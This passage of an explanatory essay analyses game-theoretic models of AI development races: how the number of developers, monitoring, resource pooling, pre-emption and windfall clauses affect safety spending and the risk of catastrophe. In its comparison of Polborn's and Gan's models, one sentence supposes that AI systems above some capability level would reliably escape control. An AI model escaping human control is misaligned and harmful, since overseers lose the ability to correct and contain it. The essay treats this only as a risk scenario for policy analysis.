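3. Safe play is favoured if 1/N is more than (1 − p_r)sH_N, that is, if p_r > 1 − 1/(sNH_N).

For two teams, NH_N is 2 × 1.5 = 3, which gives the earlier result. For five teams, H_N is about 2.283, and the boundary at s = 1.5 is 1 − 1/17.1, or about 0.94. The table also shows the threshold at which all-safe becomes a Nash equilibrium, 1 − 1/(sN).

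| Teams | All-safe is better for the teams above | All-safe is an equilibrium above | Copying favours safe play above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The compliance zone shrinks towards nothing as N grows, though with five teams it still covers risks above 0.94. Han and colleagues write that it disappears with more teams. They argue that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and one is enough to take the prize from everybody else. This argument depends heavily on luck playing no part in who wins. In the three-lab example, a lone Fast lab won only half the time, so its Careful rivals still had a reason to stay Careful.

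### The long race

In a long race, the prize is so far off that B/W is much smaller than b, and teams depend on what they earn each round. Speed hardly matters, but monitoring matters a lot because it takes away these earnings. Han and colleagues use a million rounds for this case.

Two teams do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)), a threshold that doesn't depend on s. With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.5 without monitoring and 0.33 when p_fo is 0.5. Copying favours conditionally safe teams over unsafe ones above half these values, so without monitoring, conditionally safe teams spread once p_r is above 0.25. When p_fo is 0.5, even always-safe teams have the advantage over unsafe ones at every level of risk.

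Without monitoring, the dilemma is reversed when p_r is between 0.25 and 0.5. Conditionally safe play spreads, even though the teams would earn more if they were all unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that in this range risk-taking may need encouragement and less monitoring would raise welfare.

Welfare here means the teams' average payoff, which excludes the public, and the only benefit of safety is avoiding a team's own losses. So even if developers in this zone take more precautions than is worthwhile for them, it doesn't follow that society would want them to take fewer.

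The payoff formulas also don't match the rules, which make a team's risk of a setback proportional to how often it plays unsafe. A conditionally safe team that meets an unsafe rival is unsafe in every round but the first, so over a million rounds it should face almost the full risk, but the formulas give it none. If we apply the rule to this team as well, the boundary for conditional safety without monitoring moves from 0.25 to 0.5, which is exactly where all-safe becomes better for the teams, and the reversed dilemma disappears. The dilemma remains when monitoring is strong enough for always-safe teams to do well, as at p_fo = 0.5.

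Adding teams to a long race widens the reversed dilemma, the zone in which Han and colleagues would encourage risk. With b = 6, no monitoring and the original formulas, this zone runs from 0.17 to 0.33 for two teams and from 0.17 to 0.83 for five. It widens because they assume the market stays the same size, so each team's share shrinks while each still pays the full cost of safety. A market that grew as developers entered would weaken this effect.

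The supporting information also covers a harsher form of monitoring, in which a team loses its income for many rounds after customers find out that it is unsafe. In the long race, this has the same effect as catching every unsafe team in every round. In the short race, it still changes nothing, because the team can still win the prize. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises later versions that add sanctions and voluntary commitments.

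Whether AI developers are in a short or a long race depends on how B/W, the prize divided by the number of rounds, compares with b, the income per round. Han's 2023 overview suggests that an AI able to do everything humans do would probably take very long to build, while self-driving cars safer than human drivers would come much sooner, but the number of years alone doesn't determine the kind of race. With B = 10,000 and b = 4, B/W equals b at 2,500 rounds. If the prize were a thousand times larger, they would be equal at 2.5 million. Developers who expect the winner to gain an enormous and lasting advantage are therefore in something like the short race even if the finish is a long way off. Their income from current products has the opposite effect, but it would have to be very large to outweigh such a prize.

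### When a setback hits every participant

In the model so far, an unsafe team risks only its own winnings. The supporting information adds a parameter γ, the share of its payoff that a safe team loses when an unsafe rival has a setback. At γ = 0 the setback harms only the unsafe team, and at γ = 1 the safe team also loses its entire payoff.

In the short race, a shared disaster doesn't move the boundaries, whether there are two teams or N. A safe team facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so the disaster can take only the team's small income from the market. Han and colleagues present the unchanged boundaries as a sign that their results are robust, but this result follows rather mechanically from the payoffs.

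In the long race, sharing the damage makes unsafe play more common. Safe teams now suffer from their rivals' setbacks too, so staying safe has less of an advantage over playing unsafe. At γ = 1 and without monitoring, the boundary for conditional safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement because the change falls in the zone where teams earn more by being unsafe.

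These formulas don't fully capture a shared catastrophe, because when both teams are unsafe, each loses its payoff with probability p_r regardless of what happens to its rival. Suppose instead that each unsafe team can independently cause a disaster that ruins both, as in the three-lab example. Two unsafe teams then keep their winnings with probability (1 − p_r)², and at s = 1.5 the dilemma zone in the short race runs from about 0.18 to 0.71. All-unsafe becomes a bad joint outcome at a much lower risk than before, but copying moves teams away from it at only a slightly lower risk.

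### Do laboratories copy each other?

Stafford and Trager object that this approach doesn't model developers' strategic choices, and that it assumes a process like natural selection can eliminate the unsafe ones. A few AI companies with large budgets and long-term plans do seem unlike a population of 100 teams that occasionally imitate one another.

The objection comes partly from the biological language. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) distinguishes a biological reading of such models, in which strategies multiply or go extinct, from a cultural one, in which actors change their strategies. Han and colleagues use the cultural reading, so a strategy can disappear without any developer failing. But developers may not change their strategies by copying others. Bova and colleagues concede that large companies may be more forward-looking than small ones and less likely to learn by imitation.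 They defend the method as a useful first approximation, partly because companies are uncertain what new technologies are worth and have reason to watch successful companies.

The evidence on imitation is mixed and comes mainly from studies of people. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that imitation can account for about 62 percent of strategic choices, leaving up to 38 percent unexplained. In an experiment by Domingos and Han, players responded to their rival's last move and to falling behind. Domingos and Han also added a strategy, missing from the 2019 model, that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. We can't infer much from either result about how the board of an AI company decides.

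For much of the range of risk, however, it makes no difference whether teams copy success or choose deliberately. In the short race between two teams, unsafe play is the better choice against both safe and unsafe rivals up to a p_r of 0.67, so deliberate teams limited to always safe or always unsafe would end up unsafe, as imitators do. Above 0.67, all-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria, so the method of choosing matters. Deliberate teams that trusted each other could stay safe at 0.7, where copying eventually favours unsafe play, and those that distrusted each other could stay unsafe at 0.9.

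A more serious problem is that teams that plan ahead would not limit themselves to these strategies. In a race of 100 steps at s = 1.5 against a safe rival, a team that is safe for 97 rounds and unsafe for the last two finishes in round 99, one round before its rival, and takes the whole prize. Because its risk is proportional to how often it was unsafe, its chance of a setback is only 2/99 of p_r, or less than 2 percent at p_r = 0.9. A conditionally safe rival would respond one round too late to stop it. If teams could use this strategy, all-safe would not be an equilibrium at any level of risk, so the compliance zone would exist only because the teams can't think of it. In the version in Han's 2023 overview, the race ends at random, so teams can't plan around a known last round. A small lead would still be valuable there, but a rival that noticed it would have a chance to develop unsafely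 too and catch up.

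## Does adding developers make the race more dangerous?

Adding teams usually makes the race less safe in the 2013 model, and in the evolutionary model it narrows the range of risk in which safe play spreads. Three later models give different answers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that an industry becomes more dangerous when more firms split its resources. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are worse than three or ten, at least if they fear a catastrophe more than they want to win. In Gan's model, a fourth lab makes the other three race harder under one assumption about danger and slightly less hard under another. The results differ mostly because the models hold different things fixed when a developer joins and make different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause the catastrophe.

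### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When the industry splits into more firms with the same total resources, the firms shift some of those resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

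An invented example with the same elements shows how this can happen. Equal firms race to build AGI, and each firm's chance of building it first is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The chance that a firm's AGI causes doom equals the fraction of its resources spent on speed, so a firm that spends a quarter of its resources on speed would build an AGI with a 25 percent chance of causing doom. Each firm's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AGI first, 0 if a rival does, and -1 if there is doom. For now, the example assumes that waiting carries no penalty.

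Suppose N firms all spend a fraction f on speed, and one of them raises its fraction by a small amount d.

- Its chance of being first rises by (d/f) × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Winning in place of an equally dangerous rival is worth 1 − f, the chance that the AGI is safe.
- Its own AGI becomes more dangerous by d. This matters only if the firm wins, which has probability 1/N, and it turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. The cost is 2d/N.

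The two balance when f/(1 − f) = (1 − 1/N)/2. With two firms, each therefore spends 20 percent of its resources on speed. With three, each spends 25 percent, and with four, 27 percent. The term 1 − 1/N is the chance that a rival wins, and a firm can improve its own chance only by reducing it. This term grows with the number of firms, so each firm has more to gain from speed.

Most of the increase comes with the first few firms, since the fraction never rises above a third however many join. A single firm would spend almost nothing on speed, because it has no competitors and loses nothing by waiting.

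In the example, the danger depends on the share of a firm's budget that goes to speed. If it depended instead on the amount spent on safety, splitting the pool would do harm in a second way, because each firm could afford less safety research and would probably duplicate some of its rivals' work.

### Racing towards a loss

As firms join, each one's chance of winning falls while the risk of doom rises. At some point a firm expects to lose from the arrival of AGI, even though it is one of the firms trying to build it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this point the critical market size. In the example it is three firms:

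| Firms | Spent on speed, and chance of doom | What each firm expects when somebody builds AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20% | 0.8/2 − 0.2 = 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.75/3 − 0.25 = 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 0.73/4 − 0.27 = −0.09 |

Four firms would all be better off if nobody ever built AGI, which would give each of them 0, but they race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." In the example, a firm that left would give up its chance of the prize and still face the danger from the other three. Even if those three then slowed to 25 percent, the firm that left would expect −0.25, much worse than the −0.09 it expects from racing. As in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the shared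 loss cancels out.

UChicago Harris suggests this helps explain why some leaders of AI companies warn publicly about the technology while pushing hard to develop it. It may, but a leader who simply believed their company was more careful than its rivals would behave the same way.

### More resources for each firm

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that with few firms, more resources can make the outcome safer.

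A possible reason appears if the firms in the example are impatient. Suppose they discount the future by 5 percent a year, and a firm that spent everything on speed would take ten years on average to build AGI.

With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI, so impatience as well as competition gives them a reason to hurry. If both have more resources, AGI will come fairly soon anyway, so hurrying matters less and they can shift some of their budget to safety. With four firms, each expects to lose from AGI and so has some reason to delay it. More resources weaken that reason too, because the other three will soon build AGI whatever one firm does. With exactly three firms, AGI is worth nothing to them on average, so its date doesn't matter and neither do the extra resources.

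Doubling each firm's resources lowers the risk of doom from 23.2 to 22.4 percent with two firms, leaves it at 25 percent with three, and raises it from 26.3 to 26.7 percent with four. These changes are tiny, though they could be larger under other assumptions, but the effect reverses at three firms, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict.

A limit on compute could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer can be to combine policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

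An extra developer need not add danger if it is careful enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some environments. In the patient version of the example, suppose the third developer is a public lab with the same resources as the others, but it spends only 10 percent of them on speed. The two private firms then spend 22 percent on speed, compared with 25 percent if the third developer were a private firm like them. The overall risk of doom is just under 20 percent, very slightly less than with the two private firms alone. The public lab's presence makes the private firms a little less careful, but the lab sometimes wins, and its AGI is much safer than theirs.

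### When the least careful player endangers everyone

Polborn begins with physicists in the United States and Germany who worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and wipe out life on earth. The less worried side would have decided for both whether to take that risk.

In Polborn's model, each of N players chooses a level x, which is how far it loosens the restrictions on its technology, for example how much an AI may do on its own. If any player's x reaches a threshold that nobody knows, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the danger depends only on the highest x. Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe, gains π by winning the contest, and gets 0 by surviving without winning. The contest takes the ratio form from the three-lab example, with the exponent μ now called α.

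A player that is stricter than some rival can relax its standards to that rival's level and improve its chance of winning without adding danger. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level, even if some want the prize much less than others (Polborn considers only equilibria in which players don't randomise). The player with the highest π determines whether a level can last, because that player is the first to gain by relaxing further.

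Suppose all players are at the same level and this player loosens its restrictions by 1 percent.

1. Its chance of winning rises from 1/N by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. Each point is worth π/100 to it.
2. Everyone's chance of survival falls. Polborn calls the percentage fall for a 1 percent loosening the survival elasticity. For instance, if survival falls from 0.600 to 0.588 when x goes from 100 to 101, the elasticity is about 2.
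3. In a catastrophe the player loses 1 + π/N, which is the loss of 1 plus its expected winnings.

Loosening doesn't pay if the gain in the first step is no larger than the loss from the other two. Dividing both sides by 1 + π/N gives Polborn's condition:

((N − 1)/N²) × (π/(1 + π/N)) × α ≤ survival elasticity

The left side is the pressure on each player to loosen its restrictions. It equals απ/(4 + 2π) for two players and 2απ/(9 + 3π) for three. The pressure is higher with two players if 9 + 3π is more than 8 + 4π, that is, if π is below 1. At π = 1, it is α/6 in both cases. By the same calculation, adding a fourth player reduces the pressure if π is below 5, and adding a fifth reduces it if π is below 11.

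So two competitors are the worst case only if the most eager player values the prize less than it fears the catastrophe. This is because an extra rival makes a small loosening less likely to decide who wins, while, as Polborn notes, the player's own death is just as bad for it as before. But an extra rival also reduces what each player can expect to win, which makes survival worth less, and this second effect is stronger when π is large.

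Polborn considers π below 1 a mild assumption. A player with π = 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between winning and catastrophe, and almost nobody would take that toss if the catastrophe were human extinction. The assumption is less obvious for lesser catastrophes that Polborn also has in mind, such as the sudden loss of most jobs. A company that will go bankrupt unless it wins might value the prize at many times its own loss from such an event.

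The next table gives the chance of catastrophe in the least dangerous equilibrium, if the danger rises in proportion to x:

| Players | π = 0.1, α = 3 | π = 0.1, α = 30 | π = 10, α = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40.5% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 39.1% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34.4% | 57.4% |

In the middle column, where the contest is decisive, the players still run a risk of about 40 percent even though they care ten times as much about avoiding a catastrophe as about winning.

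Polborn's formula gives lower figures for ten players than the table does, 2.6 percent at α = 3 and 21 percent at α = 30, because it comes from the condition above, which only rules out small moves. With many players, a large jump can be worthwhile even when a small step isn't, because a player that starts with a one in ten chance of winning has a lot to gain by leaving all the others behind. The table uses Polborn's fuller condition, which also covers jumps. More players still reduce the danger when π is 0.1, but considerably less than the formula implies.

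Two further assumptions may make adding players look safer than it is. The comparison holds the highest π fixed as players join, but a newcomer could be more eager than anyone already there. If a third player with π = 0.2 joins two players with π = 0.1 and α = 3, the risk rises from 6.7 to 11 percent. The figures also assume that the players settle on the best equilibrium. Dropping every restriction is also always an equilibrium, because if one rival has done so, a player that holds back gives up its chance of winning and protects nobody. Polborn notes that players who move in turn would avoid this outcome, but players who move simultaneously and distrust one another might not.

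### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, measured in months, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The share of compute each lab devotes to research stays constant. Safety research gets 5 percent of compute, and the rest goes to serving customers.

Each month that a model of a given capability is in use adds danger, and so does training a stronger model, because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

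If the labs slow down, they know more when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level. The value of a month, V, is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard, H, is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75 percent probability. If V is 1 percent a month, one more month of delay lowers H by 0.01.

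At full speed, V is about 8.3 percent a month in Gan's calibration. The extra knowledge removes about 10.8 percent and the extra exposure adds back about 2.6. A month of delay is worth this much because the labs cover the second half of the capability range in the last 3 of 18 months, and three quarters of the danger lies in that half. V would be negative if the labs learned nothing from safety research, because delay would then only add exposure. In that case, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

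Suppose N labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month later.

1. Each lab's research carries 1/N of the industry's hazard, so this lab's delay lowers the total by only V/N.
2. The lab gets its payoff a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate r.
3. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so a small delay lowers the lab's chance of winning by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) per month. Winning brings a prize Π on top of a business worth B that the lab keeps even if it loses. As a fraction of the Π/N + B that the lab expects, the loss is κ(N − 1)Π/(N(Π + NB)).

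The delay is worthwhile if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

Gan calls the right side the racing hurdle. Labs that face a higher hurdle go faster, as long as V rises with the research share, as it does over the relevant range in the baseline. Under a common rule, the hurdle is only r. Every lab then slows together, so a month of delay removes the full V and no lab's odds of winning change.

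### Two, three and four labs

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and κ at 7.5 percent, and makes the prize worth three times the business a lab keeps whether or not it wins. For three labs, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6, or about 8.3 percent a month. The table gives the results for two, three and four labs.

| Labs | Nr | Contest part | Hurdle (percent a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
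| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Both parts of the hurdle rise when a lab joins, because each lab counts a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from. But four labs already spend everything left after safety research, so adding a fifth changes nothing.

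Under a common rule, the takeoff period for three labs would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 75 percent. The labs would nearly halt capability research, giving it only 0.06 percent of their compute, and rely on the growth of compute, which doubles every six months in the model. Few governments or investors are likely to accept a delay of about four years. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be at least 47 percent.

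### How much of the haste comes from the contest?

Racing labs differ from labs under a common rule because of the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. Gan removes one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and the common rule.

If a lottery decided who got the prize, the labs would spend 0.33 percent of their compute on capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. Removing the contest first therefore closes 91 percent of the gap. If the labs still competed but each counted all the danger from its own research, they would spend 3.1 percent and the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent. Removing the hazard externality first therefore leaves 39 percent of the gap attributable to the contest. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

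The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed were three times as large. Without a contest, almost the only such gain comes from a small discount rate, so tripling it adds little. Neither force would cause much racing without the other, so a single percentage for the contest's contribution can easily mislead.

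These numbers also depend on a scenario that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from the group's worked example, as is the 40 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan uses to calculate how fast safety research reduces danger. Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research. That requires a hurdle of 8.3 percent, and discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of it, so the contest has to account for the rest. The calibration shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, but it is not independent evidence that the contest is that strong.

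If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest's share is 69 percent when Gan removes the contest first, 20 percent when Gan removes it second, and 44 percent on average. If that chance is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push the labs past the assumed speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. If κ is instead held at 7.5 percent, labs with a 9- or 12-month takeoff period race even harder.

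The scenario fixes only the product of κ and the prize's share of the industry's value, so other combinations of the two fit three labs equally well. The hurdle rises with the number of labs under every combination, but its size varies from about 4.3 to 6.1 percent for two labs and from 9.4 to 12.3 percent for four.

### Which assumptions drive the answers

In Gan's baseline, the industry's hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so adding a fourth lab makes each existing lab's research less dangerous, cutting its share of the total hazard from a third to a quarter. Gan assumes this to isolate how labs respond to one another and doesn't claim that real entrants have this effect. In another version, each lab's research carries a third of the three-lab industry's hazard, however many labs there are. The hurdle in this version is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three,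 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so each lab races slightly less hard as the number grows beyond three. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

This second version is closely related to Polborn's model. If we write π for Π/B, the contest part of the hurdle becomes

3κ × ((N − 1)/N²) × (π/(1 + π/N))

Apart from the constants, this is the left side of Polborn's condition. In Gan's baseline, N replaces the 3, so an extra lab always increases the pressure there. Gan's prize is three times B, so π is 3, which lies between Polborn's thresholds of 1 and 5. The pressure is therefore highest with three labs in both models.

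The two models still differ on the total danger. In Polborn's model, the danger depends only on the least restrained player, so ten equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than one. Gan's second version adds up the hazards from all the labs. Polborn's assumption suits a danger that comes with a certain level of capability, whoever reaches it first. If AI systems above some level would reliably escape control, a second lab at that level might add little danger. Gan's assumption suits accidents that can happen separately at each lab, such as a badly run test or the theft of a model. Real developers probably face both kinds of danger, so an extra developer probably adds some danger even if it doesn't make the others less careful.

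The answer also depends heavily on what a developer would lose in a catastrophe besides the prize. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, likewise assume that only the leader's technology creates danger, but in their model a firm loses only its profits in a catastrophe. In one of their examples, two firms that can see each other stop will go no further than the point where the hazard rate reaches β + γ/2, where β is how fast profits grow with a firm's own technology and γ is how strongly market share responds to a lead. They note that their argument for such a limit extends to more than two firms. With n firms, γ/2 becomes γ(1 − 1/n), which rises with n. With parameter values from their charts, the limit rises from a technology level of about 3.5 with two firms to 3.9 with three and 4.1 with four.

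Polborn's condition gives the same pattern if π is very large, since the left side then approaches α(N − 1)/N. The three-lab example at the start also fits this pattern, because losing the race and suffering a disaster both have a payoff of 0. Against Careful rivals, a lab does better by going Fast when q is above 0.75 with two labs, above 0.667 with three and above 0.625 with four, so each extra lab makes the others willing to accept more danger. Developers that have little to lose except the prize become more reckless as rivals join, but those that fear the catastrophe for its own sake can become more careful.

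The remaining difference between the models is how they treat resources. In the models of Gan and Polborn, a new developer takes nothing from the others, whereas in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers divide a fixed pool. In the example with impatient firms, this difference affects the arrival date of AGI more than the risk of doom. If every firm brings its own resources, going from two firms to four raises the risk from 23.2 to 26.3 percent and cuts the expected wait for AGI from about 22 years to 9.5. If the firms instead divide the pool that three of them would have had, the risk rises from 22.7 to 26.2 percent, but the wait falls only from 14.7 years to 12.7. A new company that buys chips its rivals would otherwise have bought is closer to the second case, and one that pays for new chip factories and power stations is closer to the first.

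The second developer adds far more danger than any later one. In Gan's baseline, a single lab faces the same hurdle as labs under a common rule, so the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent with one lab, 53 percent with two, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. In Polborn's model, a single developer would take no risk because it has nobody to beat. Merging three developers into two would therefore reduce the danger much less than merging them into one, and under Polborn's assumptions it could slightly increase the danger. However, a monopoly could charge customers more and would concentrate a great deal of power in one organisation, and neither Gan's payoffs nor Polborn's account for that.

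## What happens when developers pool compute and data, or agree to split the prize?

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms that draw on one pool of resources become less hasty if they merge. Rivals that stay separate can agree to split the prize, which tends to slow the race because each loses less if another wins. They can also pool compute and data, but this tends to speed up the race because each can make more progress with the resources it has.

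### When a developer deploys at a loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, has two developers who each decide when to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of a working AGI, which grows over time.
- I is the cost of deploying it, which only the leader pays.
- S is the follower's share of V.
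- p is the chance that the AGI is safe. It rises with the time spent on safety research.
- D is the damage that each developer suffers if the AGI is not safe.

The leader gets (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I, and the follower gets SpV − (1 − p)D. Two comparisons follow.

1. Leading beats following if the leader's payoff is the higher of the two. The expected damage, (1 − p)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels, which leaves V > I/((1 − 2S)p). Above this value, a developer would pre-empt its rival.
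2. Deploying is worth its risk if the leader's payoff is above zero, that is, if V > (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p).

Suppose I = 1, p = 0.8, D = 10 and S = 0.1. A developer would pre-empt its rival once V reaches 1.56, but deploying isn't worth the risk until V reaches 4.17. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At V = 3, for example, the leader expects −0.84 and the follower −1.76, so each would rather lead than follow, although both would get 0 if neither deployed.

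If both developers expect V to keep growing, they won't both wait. Each knows that its rival will want to deploy by the time V reaches 4.17, so it would rather deploy just before that. The rival can work this out too and move slightly earlier, and the same reasoning applies at every lower value until V is down to 1.56, where leading is no better than following. The argument depends on expected growth. If V were going to stay at 3, waiting would also be an equilibrium, because a developer that deployed alone would get −0.84 instead of 0. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, since the race is already under way. He contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and can keep to a safe path if the risk outweighs the advantage of being first.

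A greater danger widens the range. If D doubles to 20, the upper threshold rises to 6.94 and the lower one stays at 1.56. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes people take the danger seriously, would do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules. This is a bit too strong, because a disaster might also convince developers that their AGI is less likely to work, and that probability, p, affects both thresholds. If p fell to 0.6, the lower threshold would rise from 1.56 to 2.08, and the upper one would rise much further, from 6.94 to 9.26.

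### How splitting the prize closes the range

A larger share for the follower raises both thresholds, but raises the lower one faster. The last column of the table shows how safe the AGI would have to be for the range to disappear if the share stayed the same.

| Follower's share | Developers pre-empt above | Deploying is worth its risk above | Range disappears if p reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
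| 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 4.17 | 98.75% |
| 0.2 | 2.08 | 4.69 | 96.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.13 | 5.36 | 92.5% |
| 0.4 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 80% |

At S = 0.4, the two thresholds meet at the value where deployment becomes worthwhile for the two developers jointly, because the leader and the follower each have an expected payoff of 0 there. In general, the thresholds meet at a share of (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D). This share rises with the damage D but never reaches one half, and at D = 100 it is 0.49.

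A share above this level creates the opposite problem, because each developer would prefer the other to pay for deployment. At S = 0.45 and V = 8, for example, the leader would get 0.52 and the follower 0.88. Tan regards setting the share somewhat too high as a useful buffer, since nobody knows D or p and a delay would do much less harm than ruin.

Tan leaves the case of more than two developers to later work, but we can extend the algebra to n developers. If every loser gets the same share S, the winner keeps 1 − (n − 1)S, and the range closes at S = (1 − p)D/(I + n(1 − p)D). With three developers, each loser needs 29 percent and the winner keeps 43 percent. With five, each loser needs 18 percent and the winner keeps 27 percent. The agreement would also have to define who counts as a loser, because a guaranteed 18 percent would attract companies that had no serious chance of winning.

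### The windfall clause

In the best-known proposal of this type, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), AI companies would commit in advance to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The rates work like income tax brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent on profits between that and 1 percent of world product, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above. For example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is projected to be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion. If a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of such profits, and would owe that sum every year from 2060 on, the promise would have cost it about $650 million in present value, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash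 donor gave in 2015.

Tan cites the windfall clause as a way to raise S, but O'Keefe and colleagues would give the money to humanity broadly, so the follower might get none of it. This matters a lot in Tan's model. Suppose the follower's share is 0 and the winner donates half its profits to causes that neither developer cares about. Both thresholds then double, from 1.25 and 3.75 to 2.5 and 7.5. Pre-emption starts later, but its range doesn't close, however much the winner gives away.

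It can close if the developers value what the donations achieve. The winner has to donate two thirds of its profits if they value a donated dollar as much as a dollar of their own profit, and four fifths if they value it half as much. The $488 billion in the example is just under 10 percent of profits, which would raise the lower threshold only from 1.25 to 1.39. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to spread the gains from AI, protect people who lose their jobs, and make sure signatories always had a reason to earn more. They weren't trying to slow a race.

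*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such donations to the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues. In the earlier example with three teams, public information and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. Suppose the winner donates 75 percent of the prize, and each team values donated money half as much as profit. Winning is then worth 0.625 instead of 1, while losing to a fully safe winner is still worth 0.5. The second team no longer gains by cutting safety to overtake the leader, so the leader can be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.625, and the other two teams' payoffs each rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

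More competitors make the promise more attractive in this model. Suppose the teams must sign before they know their capabilities, the winner donates everything, e is 0.5 and M is 2. Two teams gain from signing if donated money is worth at least 58 percent as much to them as profit. For five teams, 33 percent is enough, because their race would be much more dangerous without the promise.

Each team would still prefer to stay out while the others sign. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* addresses this by having the promise take effect only if every competitor signs, so no team can benefit from the safer race without signing. But a single refusal then blocks the whole agreement, and a refusal is more likely with more developers, especially if some are in rival countries.

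### Who makes the winner pay?

The same paper calls an early promise credible because, before anyone has won but after learning everyone's capabilities, the teams usually prefer having the clause to having none. Once the winner has a working AGI, the promise can no longer make the race safer, and paying only reduces what the winner keeps. In the three-team example, the winner would have 0.625 if it paid and 1 if it didn't. If the other teams expect the winner not to pay, the second team is as tempted to overtake as it would be without the clause, and the leader's safety level falls back to 0.4.

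O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting could close many of the loopholes, but they doubt that a clause alone could stop a company from intentionally breaking its word. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If the clause is between states, there is no court to enforce it. Tan describes the clause as a treaty mechanism, but nothing in his model makes a state honour the treaty after it has won.

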